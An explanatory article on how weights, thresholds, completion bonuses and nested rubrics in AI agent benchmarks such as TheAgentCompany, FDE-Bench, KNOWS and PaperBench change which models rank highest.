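# Weighted partial-credit scoring in AI agent benchmarks: how the points on each check shape what is rewarded

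## From checks to a score: weights, thresholds and pass/fail

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running commands, searching the web or filling in forms. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of jobs for agents and a method of grading the results. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and check whether a new version improves on the old one. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls each job a task and each attempt a trial, though most papers call an attempt a "run". The guide adds that a test of "an agent" always tests both the model and the software around it. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 everyday computer errands, calls that pair a configuration.

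A check is a yes/no test of what the agent did, and either a program or another language model decides whether the agent passes. A program might run the agent's code, or look in a database to see whether a flight reservation exists. Programs are fast and cheap, and they give the same verdict when rerun, but they can be too literal. Anthropic describes a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…. A language model used this way is called a judge. It reads a written criterion and the agent's output, so it can grade reports and emails that string matching can't, but it also makes mistakes. When Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of decisions without seeing the judge's verdicts, the judge matched the human label on 250 of 278.

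A short factual question needs one check. A long job has parts, and an agent can get some of them right. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, has 8.4 checks per task on average, and Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIFESEARCH*, had experts write nearly 20 for each of 203 web research tasks. An example from Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, gives an idea of what a single verdict leaves out. Three runs of one sales-analysis task all ended in the same FAIL, although they had met three, five and nine of its nine requirements. (In the last run the log showed every requirement met, and the official test still rejected the saved file.)

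The checks on a task need not count equally. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *FinFIRST*, a benchmark of 123 financial research questions, had experts put points beside each check. One question asks for Meta's 2025 advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue. Its seven checks share 100 points:

| Check | Points |
|---|---|
| Identifies Meta's official disclosures | 10 |
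| Identifies the industry revenue report | 10 |
| Extracts Meta's four quarterly figures | 30 |
| Extracts the US social media total | 20 |
| Adds up the four quarters | 10 |
| Divides one total by the other | 10 |
| Reports 72.45%, to the right precision | 10 |

### Three scoring rules

Number the checks of a task from 1 to m. Let wᵢ be the weight of check i, meaning the points it adds when the agent passes it, and let zᵢ be 1 if the agent passes check i and 0 if it fails. The weighted score is then the weight of the passed checks divided by the weight of all of them:

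weighted score = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

It runs from 0 to 1. Take an agent that finds both sources for the Meta question and copies out every figure correctly, but then adds up the quarters wrongly. It fails the last three checks and scores 0.70, with a wrong answer. The strict pass gives the same run nothing:

strict pass = 1 if every zᵢ = 1, otherwise 0

*MyPCBench* (2026), which sets agents personal errands on a simulated desktop, reports these two numbers side by side. Between them lies the threshold pass, which needs one more choice, the pass threshold t:

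threshold pass = 1 if the weighted score is at least t, otherwise 0

Microsoft's *Scoring*, a documentation page for its agent-testing tool Vally, gives an example with two checks, weighted 1.0 and 0.5. An agent that passes only the heavier check scores 1.0/1.5, or 0.67, and so fails a threshold of 0.7. *EverydayBench* (2026) sets its threshold at 0.85. A strict pass, which requires passing every check, is the same as a threshold of 1, provided every check has some weight.

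Turning runs into a benchmark score takes two rounds of averaging. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, averages a model's five runs on each task, then averages the task scores, counting every task equally. LIFESEARCH also counts tasks equally. Its weighted score divides by the total weight, so a task with forty checks counts no more than a task with five. Under the strict and threshold rules, each run scores 0 or 1, and the average is the share of runs that pass.

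### Agents A and B

Suppose a task has five checks of equal weight. Agent A passes checks 1 to 4 in every run and never passes check 5. Agent B passes all five in 60% of its runs and none in the rest.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Strict pass | 0 | 0.6 |
| Threshold pass, t = 0.75 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Threshold pass, t = 0.85 | 0 | 0.6 |

The leader changes three times across the rows, even though the agents stay the same. A's score of 0.8 always clears the lower threshold and never clears the higher one. B's runs all score 1 or 0, so B gets 0.6 under every rule.

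Weights can also put B ahead. If check 5 weighs x times as much as each of the others, A's weighted score is 4/(4 + x) and B's stays at 0.6. The two scores are equal when x is about 2.67, and B leads when x is larger.

Which agent is better depends on what happens after the run. Someone who can do the fifth step by hand would choose A. If they can instead tell a good result from a bad one and try again, they would choose B. A could be rerun indefinitely without finishing, while B succeeds at least once in three attempts about 94% of the time if its runs are independent.

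### Where the gap between two models comes from

Write pᵢ for the share of runs in which an agent passes check i, and let dᵢ be A's pass rate on that check minus B's. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1. The gap between the two expected weighted scores is then

score of A − score of B = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₘdₘ

Each of the first four checks adds 0.2 × 0.4 to A's lead over B, for a total of 0.32, and the fifth subtracts 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12, which leaves the 0.20 in the table. If check 5 has a share w of the total weight, A's lead is 0.4 − w, so B moves ahead once that check carries more than 40% of the points. This threshold is equivalent to the earlier figure of 2.67.

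A check on which both agents do equally well has d = 0 and adds nothing to the gap, however many points it carries. A check's written weight can therefore differ from its effective weight, which is how much it changes the differences between models. For example, if we add a sixth check that A and B both always pass, such as whether the output file exists, and give it half of all the points, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.8. Both scores rise and the gap halves, but A still ranks ahead of B.

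A check that both agents pass equally often can still change their ranking in two ways. First, its points come out of the other checks on the same task, which can matter once several tasks are averaged. If B leads by 0.15 on a second task, A is ahead overall before the sixth check is added (0.20 against 0.15) and behind afterwards (0.10 against 0.15). Second, the added points can lift an agent over a pass threshold. A's score rises from 0.8, which never met the 0.85 threshold, to 0.9, which meets it in every run. A therefore moves from last to first, even though B passes the sixth check just as often.

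### Passing separately and passing together

The gap formula uses only each check's pass rate. This is true of weighted scores in general, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the parts are correlated. The strict pass rate also depends heavily on whether the checks pass in the same runs.

Weighted scoring and strict pass/fail can rank two agents differently, even with only two checks of equal weight. Suppose Agent C passes each check in 60% of runs but both in only 20%, so it passes exactly one in the other 80%. Agent D passes both checks in half its runs and neither in the other half. C leads on the weighted score, 0.6 to 0.5, but D leads on strict pass, which requires both checks, 0.5 to 0.2.

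The weighted score and the strict pass rate can differ more as the number of checks grows. Ten checks that are each passed 90% of the time give an expected weighted score of 0.9, however the failures are distributed across runs. The strict pass rate does depend on that distribution. It is about 35% (0.9^10) if the failures are independent, 90% if they all occur in the same runs, and zero if every run has exactly one failure.

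Real agents mostly pass more tasks than they would if their checks failed independently. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 tasks in which other agents give the model contradictory or outdated reports, and calculated how many tasks each model would pass under that assumption.

| Model | Checks passed | Tasks passed | Tasks expected if checks were independent |
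|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 55.8% | 21.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8% | 19.8% | 8.6% |

Kimi K3 passes fewer checks than GPT-5.6 Luna but more whole tasks. The two-point difference in whole tasks passed is within the margin of error, so it doesn't establish that Kimi K3 is better at completing tasks. All 15 models pass more whole tasks than they would if checks failed independently, and this excess is much too large to be noise. Part of it presumably arises because some tasks are easier than others, so the passed checks cluster in the same tasks. Lai and colleagues also found that on short tasks, one failed check tends to be accompanied by others, whereas on tasks of twelve or more steps, failures are close to independent.

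In FinFIRST, the two scoring rules produce different leaders. Claude Opus 5 has the higher weighted score, 87.6% against 85.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol has more strict passes, 88 questions against 85. The weighted ranking depends on missing answers, six from Sol and one from Opus 5, because Wang and colleagues count every check on a missing answer as failed. Over the questions each model answered, Sol would lead on the weighted score too, by roughly 90.3% to 88.3%. This is a mild form of the A and B pattern, since a missing answer lowers the weighted score more than a near miss does, but each counts as one failed question under strict pass.

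### For and against partial credit

The practical case for partial credit is strongest on hard benchmarks, where few runs fully succeed. Four of the seven models that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested earned full credit on between 1.0% and 3.8% of their runs, so pass/fail scoring would have put all four within three points of each other. Their weighted scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three. Failed runs also differ in how many checks they pass. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of research tasks, the stronger agents passed about 65% of the checks on tasks they failed, and the weaker ones about 52%. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, which it calls "meaningfully better than one that fails immediately".

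*KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, objects to partial credit on the grounds that a financial model with the wrong discount rate has negative value, however well written the rest is, because somebody may act on it. It therefore includes critical checks, and failing one sets the whole score to zero. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software firm, is milder and awards a completion bonus of half the score only when every check passes. In *sudo L7*, a set of 60 tasks for senior software engineers, Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) apply a strict rule to the 374 most serious of their 1,287 checks. A single confident claim that the work does not support can cause an otherwise strong attempt to fail. They intend this, arguing that one overstated claim in a colleague's report makes a reviewer doubt the rest. They also compute a partial-credit score, but the leaderboard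 shows the pass rate.

The usefulness of a partial score depends largely on whether somebody would notice the missing piece and could easily supply it. A missing refund is easy to spot, but a wrong discount rate is not, so a score of 0.8 for work with that error is worse than no score.

One ShellBench task shows how awkward the choice can be. The agent has to pick a restaurant that a whole dinner party can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that settled the budget and the timing. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed all nine checks, and 331 failed only on naming the files. Koc and colleagues give credit only when every check passes, so those 331 got the same zero as an attempt that chose a restaurant closed for a private event. That is unreasonable for a user who only wants a place to eat. But the request did ask for the files, and a user who needs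 to verify the choice would have to search the folder for them.

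## TheAgentCompany: half the score reserved for finishing

TheAgentCompany (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives credit for unfinished work, but an agent must pass every check to earn half or more of a task's score. The benchmark simulates a software start-up with its own code host, file store, project tracker and chat service. The agent works there as an employee on 175 tasks from engineering, project management, human resources, finance and administration. Another language model plays the agent's colleagues, who often have information missing from the instructions.

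Xu and colleagues call their checks "checkpoints" and gave each one points according to its importance to the task. Someone who had not written the tasks then reviewed the points for consistency. Difficulty also affected some of the points. One task asks the agent to build and run JanusGraph, a graph database. Downloading the code earns 1 point, building it earns 3 and getting the server to answer earns 2. The paper explains that building earns 3 points because the agent has to change a setting before the build will work, a reason that has more to do with difficulty than importance.

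A longer task has the agent close out a two-week work period, or sprint, for a database project called RisingWave. The paper follows one attempt through its five steps:

| Step | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Move unfinished issues to the next sprint | 2 | 2 |
| Notify the people responsible for them | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the code and run a test-coverage script | 2 | 1 |
| Write a summary report and share it | 2 | 0 |
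| Revise the report after the manager's feedback | 1 | 0 |

The agent copied the code but never got the coverage figures, so it earned one of the two points on the third checkpoint. A checkpoint that gives partial credit is in effect two smaller checks. The agent finished with 4 of 8 points and a score of 0.25.

### The formula and what it pays

The score is 0.25 and not 0.5 because of the completion bonus:

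score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every check passes, otherwise 0)

On a task with four one-point checks, an agent scores 0.125 for passing one, 0.25 for two, 0.375 for three and 1 for all four. The fourth check passed therefore adds 0.625, five times as much as each earlier one. With n equal checks, the last one passed adds n + 1 times as much as each of the others.

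An agent that misses any check, even the easiest, loses the whole bonus. On the sprint task, an agent that did everything except revise the report would score 7/16, or about 0.44, which seems harsh for a report that needs one more edit. On the JanusGraph task, an agent that built the software but couldn't get the server to answer would score 0.33, which is arguably generous, since the user asked for a running server. The same formula applies in both cases, and it keeps the score of any unfinished task below 0.5.

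Reserving half the score for finishing reverses the ranking of agents A and B, which score 0.8 and 0.6 under plain weighting. A never passes its fifth check, so its score drops to 0.4. B still averages 0.6 because each of its runs passes either every check or none.

The size of the bonus at which they change places is easy to find. Let b be the share of the score that depends on full completion. A scores 0.8 × (1 − b) and B scores 0.6 whatever b is, so the two are level when b = 0.25. More generally, suppose one agent leads by P in its average share of points and the other leads by F in its rate of full completion. Then

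break-even bonus share = P / (P + F)

For A and B, that is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), which is again 0.25. With a bonus of one half, the agent that completes more tasks scores higher whenever its lead in completed tasks is larger than the other agent's lead in points.

Xu and colleagues say they want to reward partial progress "while strongly incentivizing full task completion". That goal is a reason to have a completion bonus, but not to choose 0.5 over 0.2 or 0.7. A smaller bonus would be reasonable for a benchmark whose users could easily finish a job by hand.

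### Do the two columns rank models differently?

In the original results, the best configuration, Gemini 2.5 Pro running in the OpenHands agent software, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (Soni, Li and colleagues, 2026) later improved on both figures with OpenHands-Versa, which adds visual browsing and web search. The latest results on all 175 tasks seem to be those in *Learning on the Job* (2025) for MUSE, an agent that keeps notes on what worked in earlier tasks.

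In the table below, the average share of points follows from the two published figures: double the score and subtract the completion rate.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Average share of points | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-4o | 8.6% | 24.8% | 16.7% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4% | 26.6% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.0% | 44.8% | 34.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.3% | 46.5% | 36.4% |
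| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 48.3% | 39.3% |
| OpenHands-Versa, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.9% | 49.5% | 40.2% |
| OpenHands-Versa, Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.1% | 53.2% | 43.2% |
| MUSE, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.1% | 62.4% | 51.8% |

MUSE had an advantage because it built up its notes by working through 18 of the benchmark's tasks three times, and those 18 are among the 175 in its final score. Every model here dates from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are no guide to how current agents would perform.

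The order in this table is the same whichever column one sorts by. In the original paper, completion rate and score also rank all thirteen configurations in the same order, except for two near the bottom that tie on completed tasks. Ranking by average share of points would swap one pair. OWL RolePlay, a team of agents running GPT-4o and o3-mini, earns a slightly larger share than OpenHands with Qwen 2.5 72B (both are at about 18%), but it completes fewer tasks, 4.0% against 5.7%, so the bonus for finishing puts it behind on score.

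The bonus explains much of the agreement between completion rate and score. A completed task scores 1, so the overall score equals the completion rate plus half of the points the agent earned on tasks it didn't finish. Across all these configurations, the completion rate ranges from 1% to 41%, while unfinished tasks add between 3 and 11 percentage points, so the score mostly tracks the completion rate.

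The two rankings do disagree on some subsets of the tasks. On the 70 tasks that use the file store, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed nine and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eight, but Claude scored higher, 24.0% to 22.4%, because it earned more points on the tasks it left unfinished. By the break-even formula, the bonus would have to exceed about 76% of the score for Gemini to move ahead. The models differ by only one completed task, so neither ordering is strong evidence of which is better.

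*Learning on the Job* also adds up the raw points over all tasks, and on that total Gemini 2.5 Pro beats OpenHands-Versa with Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 361 points to 353 out of 776, even though Claude has the higher score. The order reverses because pooling the points lets a twelve-point task count twelve times as much as a one-point task. The bonus doesn't cause the reversal, since Claude already leads on the average share of points, 49.5% to 48.3%, before the bonus.

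### When a check is wrong

A completion bonus increases the effect of grading mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Agent Company*, a reimplementation of the benchmark, lists several scorers that reject correct answers over formatting or apply very stringent criteria. It includes the scorer for a research-paper question-answering task among the stringent ones. MUSE earned 10 of the 12 points on that task and scored 0.42. If the other two points were wrongly withheld, that score is 0.58 too low, whereas a plain share of points would be 0.17 too low.

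Xu and colleagues guard against part of this by granting full credit when an evaluator misjudges an intermediate step but the final deliverable is sound.

Milsom's (2025) master's dissertation, *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, turned a similar idea into a routine scoring rule. It adapts TheAgentCompany to the work of a wealth manager's assistant, with twelve new tasks and a customer database. Milsom objected that the original checks were often few and heavily weighted, so it was hard to tell from a failure where the agent went wrong. For instance, one of the original finance tasks gives 5 of its 8 points for answering all 16 questions on a tax form correctly, so an agent that gets 15 right earns none of those 5 points.

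The new tasks have three to five checks each, with small point budgets. In the simplest task, the agent has to work out a client's net worth:

| Check | Points |
|---|---|
| Reads the client's assets and liabilities | 1 |
| Computes the correct totals | 1 |
| Saves a one-line file in the right folder and exact format | 2 |

In one task, the agent prepares a year-end tax summary and can earn one point on each of four checks. It must open three source files, get the totals right, save the report in the right place and follow the required format. A program decides the first check by searching the log of the agent's actions for signs that it opened the files. The log can lack those signs even when the agent did read the files, so Milsom credits the first check whenever the final report is fully correct. Without this rule, one missing log line would leave an agent that wrote a perfect report with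 three points of four, and TheAgentCompany's formula would score it 0.375.

The rule rewards a correct result however the agent reached it, even if the agent never opened the files and found the totals already written down somewhere. The risk of undeserved credit is small for a tax report with several figures to get right. It would be larger for a yes-or-no answer, where a lucky guess would also earn the points for research. Completing the earlier steps does not earn the points for the final result, so an agent that reads and adds up everything correctly but saves the net-worth file in the wrong format gets two points of four.

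With GPT-4o, the agent earned 24 of 49 points on the new tasks and completed two of the twelve. On twelve finance tasks from the original benchmark, it earned 8 of 54 points and completed none. Milsom attributes the higher score to better checks and not simply to easier tasks, but the comparison can't show this because the tasks, files and graders all changed together. Grading the same runs under both sets of checks would have been a fairer test.

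### A gentler slope: Vietnam's 2025 examination

A scoring rule can favour complete work without a sudden jump at the end. Since 2025, Vietnam's national high-school graduation examination has included questions made of four true/false statements. One correct statement earns 0.10 of a point, two earn 0.25, three earn 0.50 and all four earn 1. The steps grow from 0.10 to 0.15, 0.25 and 0.50, so the last correct statement pays as much as the first three together. Here is how that ladder compares with proportional credit and with TheAgentCompany's formula on four equal checks:

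| Parts correct | Proportional | Vietnamese ladder | Half held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models under the ministry's own marking rules, using 632 questions and the official answer keys from 21 exams in 11 subjects. It compared each model's score on the true/false questions with the score it would have received under proportional credit. The official rules gave the models between 0.020 and 0.159 fewer points per question. A loss of 0.042 moved Qwen3.5-27B from the 90th percentile of human candidates to the 77th on the 2025 history exam.

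Claude Sonnet 5 judged 93.5% of the statements correctly. Nguyen and colleagues calculated that a model with exactly this accuracy could earn from 0.869 to 0.932 points per question, depending only on how its errors are grouped.

The range comes from the ladder, which deducts 0.50 for the first mistake in a question, 0.25 for the second, 0.15 for the third and 0.10 for the fourth. Sonnet 5's accuracy means it misjudged 22 statements across 84 questions. If each mistake falls in a different question, all 22 lose the full 0.50, and the average score is 0.869. If the mistakes fall in as few questions as possible, five questions are entirely wrong, a sixth is half wrong and the other 78 get full marks, for an average of 0.932. Sonnet 5 scored 0.881, near the bottom of the range, so its errors were fairly scattered. Qwen3.5-27B judged fewer statements correctly, 92.6%, but scored slightly higher,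 at 0.884.

TheAgentCompany's formula would widen the range. With the same 22 errors, the average score would be 0.836 if the errors were scattered across runs and 0.932 if they were packed into the same runs, because the first missed check lowers a run's score by 0.625 and each later one by only 0.125. Agent B is the extreme case, with all its failures in the same runs.

Scoring that favors clustered errors can rank blind guessing above a model's answers. On the 2026 biology exam, Nguyen and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-27B with a fixed string of true/false answers repeated for every question. Both got 11 of 16 statements right. The model got 3, 2, 3 and 3 right on the four questions and earned 1.75 points, while the fixed string got 2, 4, 1 and 4 right and earned 2.35. Reserving half the score for fully correct questions would have widened the gap from 0.6 points to 1, with the model earning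 1.375 and the string 2.375.

This worry applies only partly to agent benchmarks, because an agent can't get a database server running by guessing, the way a guesser can get half of a set of true/false statements right. The more general point still applies, since both rules favour an agent that is excellent on some tasks and hopeless on others over one that is nearly right on all of them.

### One number or two

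The bonus also combines partial progress and full completion into one score, though a reader may want to see them separately. Agent A scores 0.4 by doing most of every task but never finishing one. Another agent could score 0.4 by finishing 40% of its tasks and achieving nothing on the rest. Someone choosing between the two agents couldn't tell them apart from the score alone.

A benchmark can publish both the score and the completion rate. Xu and colleagues do, which is why the share of points could be recovered above. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately reports a pass/fail verdict and a separate figure for progress instead of a blended score. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, also keeps the two separate, reporting a success rate and the share of checks passed.

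That reply is convincing for a published table, where the blended score adds little. A blend is still useful when a developer needs one number, for instance to choose automatically between two versions of an agent. The developer then has to decide how much credit an unfinished job should get, and the benchmark's 0.5 may not be right for that product.

Reporting the pass rate and the score separately lets readers decide how much weight to give finished work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard of 122 professional tasks, lists both for each configuration. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, a difference of one task, but Astra has the higher score, 73.1% to 71.6%. A half-and-half blend would give Opus 5.5 57.5% and Astra 57.9%, which looks like a tie and hides the disagreement. The two would tie exactly if the bonus for finishing made up about 0.65 of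 the blended score. A buyer who gives finished work more weight than that would pick Opus 5.5, though a difference of one task in 122 may be too small to rely on.

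## FDE-Bench, KNOWS and PaperBench: how the number and nesting of checks set their weight

Counting every check equally avoids choosing points, but it still weights the task, because an aspect split into ten checks counts ten times as much as an aspect tested once. Suppose a report has to reach the right figure and follow a house style, and the benchmark has one check on the figure and ten on the style only because style checks were easier to think of. A report that passes every style check but has the wrong figure scores 10/11, or 0.91, while one that has the right figure but fails every style check scores 1/11, or 0.09.

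With equal points, the share of the score that depends on one aspect is

share of an aspect = number of checks on it / number of checks on the task

The benchmarks below each limit the effect of these counts in a different way.

### One failed check, five scores

Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *FDE-Bench*, ran into the problem during a pilot. Their benchmark has 136 tasks in which an agent receives an application and writes or repairs the configuration that turns it into a running service. After the agent submits its files, the grading software rebuilds the service from scratch and runs hidden checks, about 16 per task on average. The checks fall into four layers:

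| Layer | What the checks test |
|---|---|
| Build | The software packages build and respect the stated limits |
| Readiness | The services start and stay up for a set time |
| Behavior | Requests get correct answers, and alerts fire when they should |
| Conformance | The setup follows the specification, for instance on size limits and plaintext passwords |

In the pilot, the behavior and conformance layers each earned credit for the share of their checks that passed. A single failed check produced five different scores across seven tasks because the tasks had different numbers of checks. If the behavior layer is worth 0.35, for example, one failure among two checks lowers the score by 0.175, while one failure among ten lowers it by 0.035.

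Ding and colleagues now apply a strict pass to each layer, and each layer is worth 0.25. Let b, r, e and c be 1 if the build, readiness, behavior and conformance layers pass, and 0 otherwise. Then

score = 0.25 × (b + br + bre + brc)

Because the terms are multiplied, a failed build earns nothing, and a service that never becomes ready gets no credit for behavior or conformance. Behavior and conformance don't depend on each other. Every task therefore has the same five possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, however many checks it has.

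The layers originally had weights of 0.20, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.20. Here is what each outcome earns under the two sets of weights:

| Layers passed | Original weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Build | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Build and readiness | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Build, readiness and conformance | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Build, readiness and behavior | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| All four | 1 | 1 |

Under the original weights, a service that worked but broke a rule in the specification scored higher than one that followed the rules but gave wrong answers. With equal weights, they score the same. Most customers would probably prefer the working service, though perhaps not if it broke the ban on plaintext passwords.

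Ding and colleagues re-scored 952 runs, one for each of seven models on each task. Average scores changed slightly, from 0.851 to 0.857 for Gemini 3.6 Flash in first place and from 0.699 to 0.719 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in last. Some orderings and ties changed within the areas of containers, orchestration and monitoring, but the overall order stayed the same, as did every verdict on whether a run had fully solved its task.

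The verdicts could not have changed, since a full solution requires all four layers whatever their weights. The stable ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 639 of the 952 runs passed every layer and 52 failed to build, so they score 1 and 0 respectively under any weights. Only the scores of the other 261 runs, about 27%, could change, and none by more than 0.10.

Adding checks to a layer no longer increases its weight, but it still makes the layer harder to pass, because every check must pass. The change also removes partial credit within a layer. That seems reasonable for a deployment benchmark, where one broken connection can make the service useless, but it would be a serious drawback in grading a long research report.

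### Counting checks or counting groups

KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 web research tasks by Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, keeps the partial credit and reports it in several ways. The agent has to search the live web and turn what it finds into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task has between 9 and 70 checks, in four to nine groups. (Gill and colleagues call each group a "checkpoint", the word that TheAgentCompany uses for a single check.)

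They compute four measures from the same verdicts and list them from strictest to loosest:

| Measure | How it scores one task |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Strict pass over all checks |
| Average successful checkpoints | Share of groups in which every check passes |
| Average checkpoint fraction | Share of checks passed within each group, averaged over the groups |
| Step fraction | Share of all checks passed |

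A hypothetical slide-deck task has two checks on the title slide, eight on the content slides and two on the summary. Agent E passes both title checks, four content checks and one summary check. Agent F passes one title check, all eight content checks and neither summary check.

| Measure | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0 | 0 |
| Average successful checkpoints | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
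| Average checkpoint fraction | (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67 | (0.5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.50 |
| Step fraction | 7/12 = 0.58 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

E and F tie on the two strict measures. E leads on the third measure and F on the fourth because those two weight the checks differently. The step fraction makes every check worth 1/12 of the score. The average checkpoint fraction gives each group of checks a third of the score, so a title-slide check is worth 1/6 and a content-slide check 1/24.

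The table shows the real results for all 110 tasks. "With screenshots" means that the model saw both images and a text description of the page.

| Configuration | Success rate | Successful checkpoints | Checkpoint fraction | Step fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | 2.7% | 35.4% | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.5, with screenshots | 0 | 21.8% | 49.5% | 46.7% |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 0 | 21.6% | 45.4% | 40.6% |
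| GPT-5.5, text only | 0 | 20.6% | 41.9% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with screenshots | 0 | 16.7% | 42.5% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, text only | 0 | 12.6% | 31.1% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text only | 0 | 6.4% | 17.0% | 13.6% |

Comet, a browser agent that runs Claude Opus 4.7, leads on every measure, and the success rate doesn't distinguish the other six agents. The three partial-credit measures give the same ranking except in fourth and fifth place, where text-only GPT-5.5 completes more whole groups but Claude Opus 4.7 with screenshots passes more checks.

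The rankings differ more on the 25 document tasks, where ChatGPT Atlas comes second on successful checkpoints, fourth on the checkpoint fraction and fifth on the step fraction. But Atlas is only 0.6 points ahead of third place on successful checkpoints and 0.5 points behind fourth on the step fraction. An expert who reviewed 100 of the grading software's verdicts agreed with 82 of them, so gaps this small are weak evidence of a real difference.

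The step fraction should be the loosest measure according to Gill and colleagues' ordering, yet it is lower than the checkpoint fraction for all seven configurations. Neither measure is in fact always the looser one. For one task,

step fraction − checkpoint fraction = covariance of group size and share passed / average group size

The difference is negative when an agent passes a smaller share of the checks in larger groups, as Agent E does. The real agents evidently tended to do worse on the groups with more checks. Those groups might be harder, or a single fault might have caused many of their checks to fail at once.

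One fault can fail many checks, as happened with Comet. It passed only 60.8% of the checks that look up a file's structure, the lowest rate for any kind of comparison the grading software could complete. Of its 124 failures on these checks, 84 came from a single seed task, which Gill and colleagues also adapted into variants. Comet had built a deck without the requested slide structure. Leaving out those 84 checks would raise its pass rate to about 83%, level with its rate on exact-match checks, its best kind. The original figure therefore largely reflects one mistake rather than a general weakness.

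Passing many checks also doesn't make the result usable. On one slide task, Comet scored 0.54 on the checkpoint fraction and 0.59 on the step fraction, but Gill and colleagues describe the deck as a visual mess. Comet's score for successful checkpoints was 0.14, or one complete group out of seven. That measure best reflected the deck's value, presumably because a half-finished slide is often no use to a presenter.

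### Multiplying weights down a tree

Groups of checks can contain smaller groups. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, grades attempts to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper has a tree of requirements. The root requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. The branches divide this into smaller requirements, and the leaves are yes/no checks that a judge decides. Every requirement has a weight relative to the others under the same parent. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and this calculation repeats at each level up to the root.

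The share of the total that depends on one leaf is therefore a product:

share of a leaf = (its weight / total weight under its parent) × (its parent's weight / total weight at that level) × …

Consider an invented tree whose root has three branches, with weight 1 for preparing the data, 3 for implementing the method and 2 for matching the results. The method branch has two children of equal weight, the model and the training procedure. Under training there are three leaves, with weights of 2 for the optimizer, 2 for the loss function and 1 for the learning rate. The optimizer leaf is worth

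2/5 × 1/2 × 3/6 = 0.10

If an author splits the optimizer into ten smaller checks of equal weight beneath it, each is worth 0.01 and the total stays at 0.10. If the author instead places the ten checks directly under training, each with weight 2, together they make up 20/23 of that branch, or about 0.22 of the whole score. They can never exceed 0.25, the training branch's total. Nesting therefore stops a long list from taking points from other branches, but the author still has to group related checks within a branch.

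Averaging over papers matters in PaperBench because its trees vary widely in size. They have 8,316 leaves in total, ranging from 69 for one paper to 1,963 for a paper on training neural networks that solve physics equations. If every leaf counted equally, the paper with the largest tree would determine 24% of the overall score and the one with the smallest less than 1%. With averaging, each paper determines 5%, so an average leaf in the smallest tree is worth 28 times as much as one in the largest.

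Two research engineers drafted each tree, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's original authors checked it and gave expert input. The weights are meant to reflect importance, not difficulty. Starace and colleagues estimate that the work took many tens of hours per paper, and they acknowledge that there are "many different realizations of our paper rubrics which are no less valid".

In the main 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, OpenAI's o1 13.2% and the other four models 6.0% or less. The ranking depended heavily on the agent software. With a version that made agents work until time ran out, o1 rose to 24.4% and Sonnet fell to 16.1%. On a subset of three papers, the best of three attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 reached 26.6%.

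These models are now far behind the frontier. The newer *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tests paper reproduction across several disciplines. GPT-6 Astra has the highest partial score, 59.1%, but exceeds the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 of 93 tasks. The two benchmarks use different papers and checks, so the rise from 21% to 59% doesn't measure progress.

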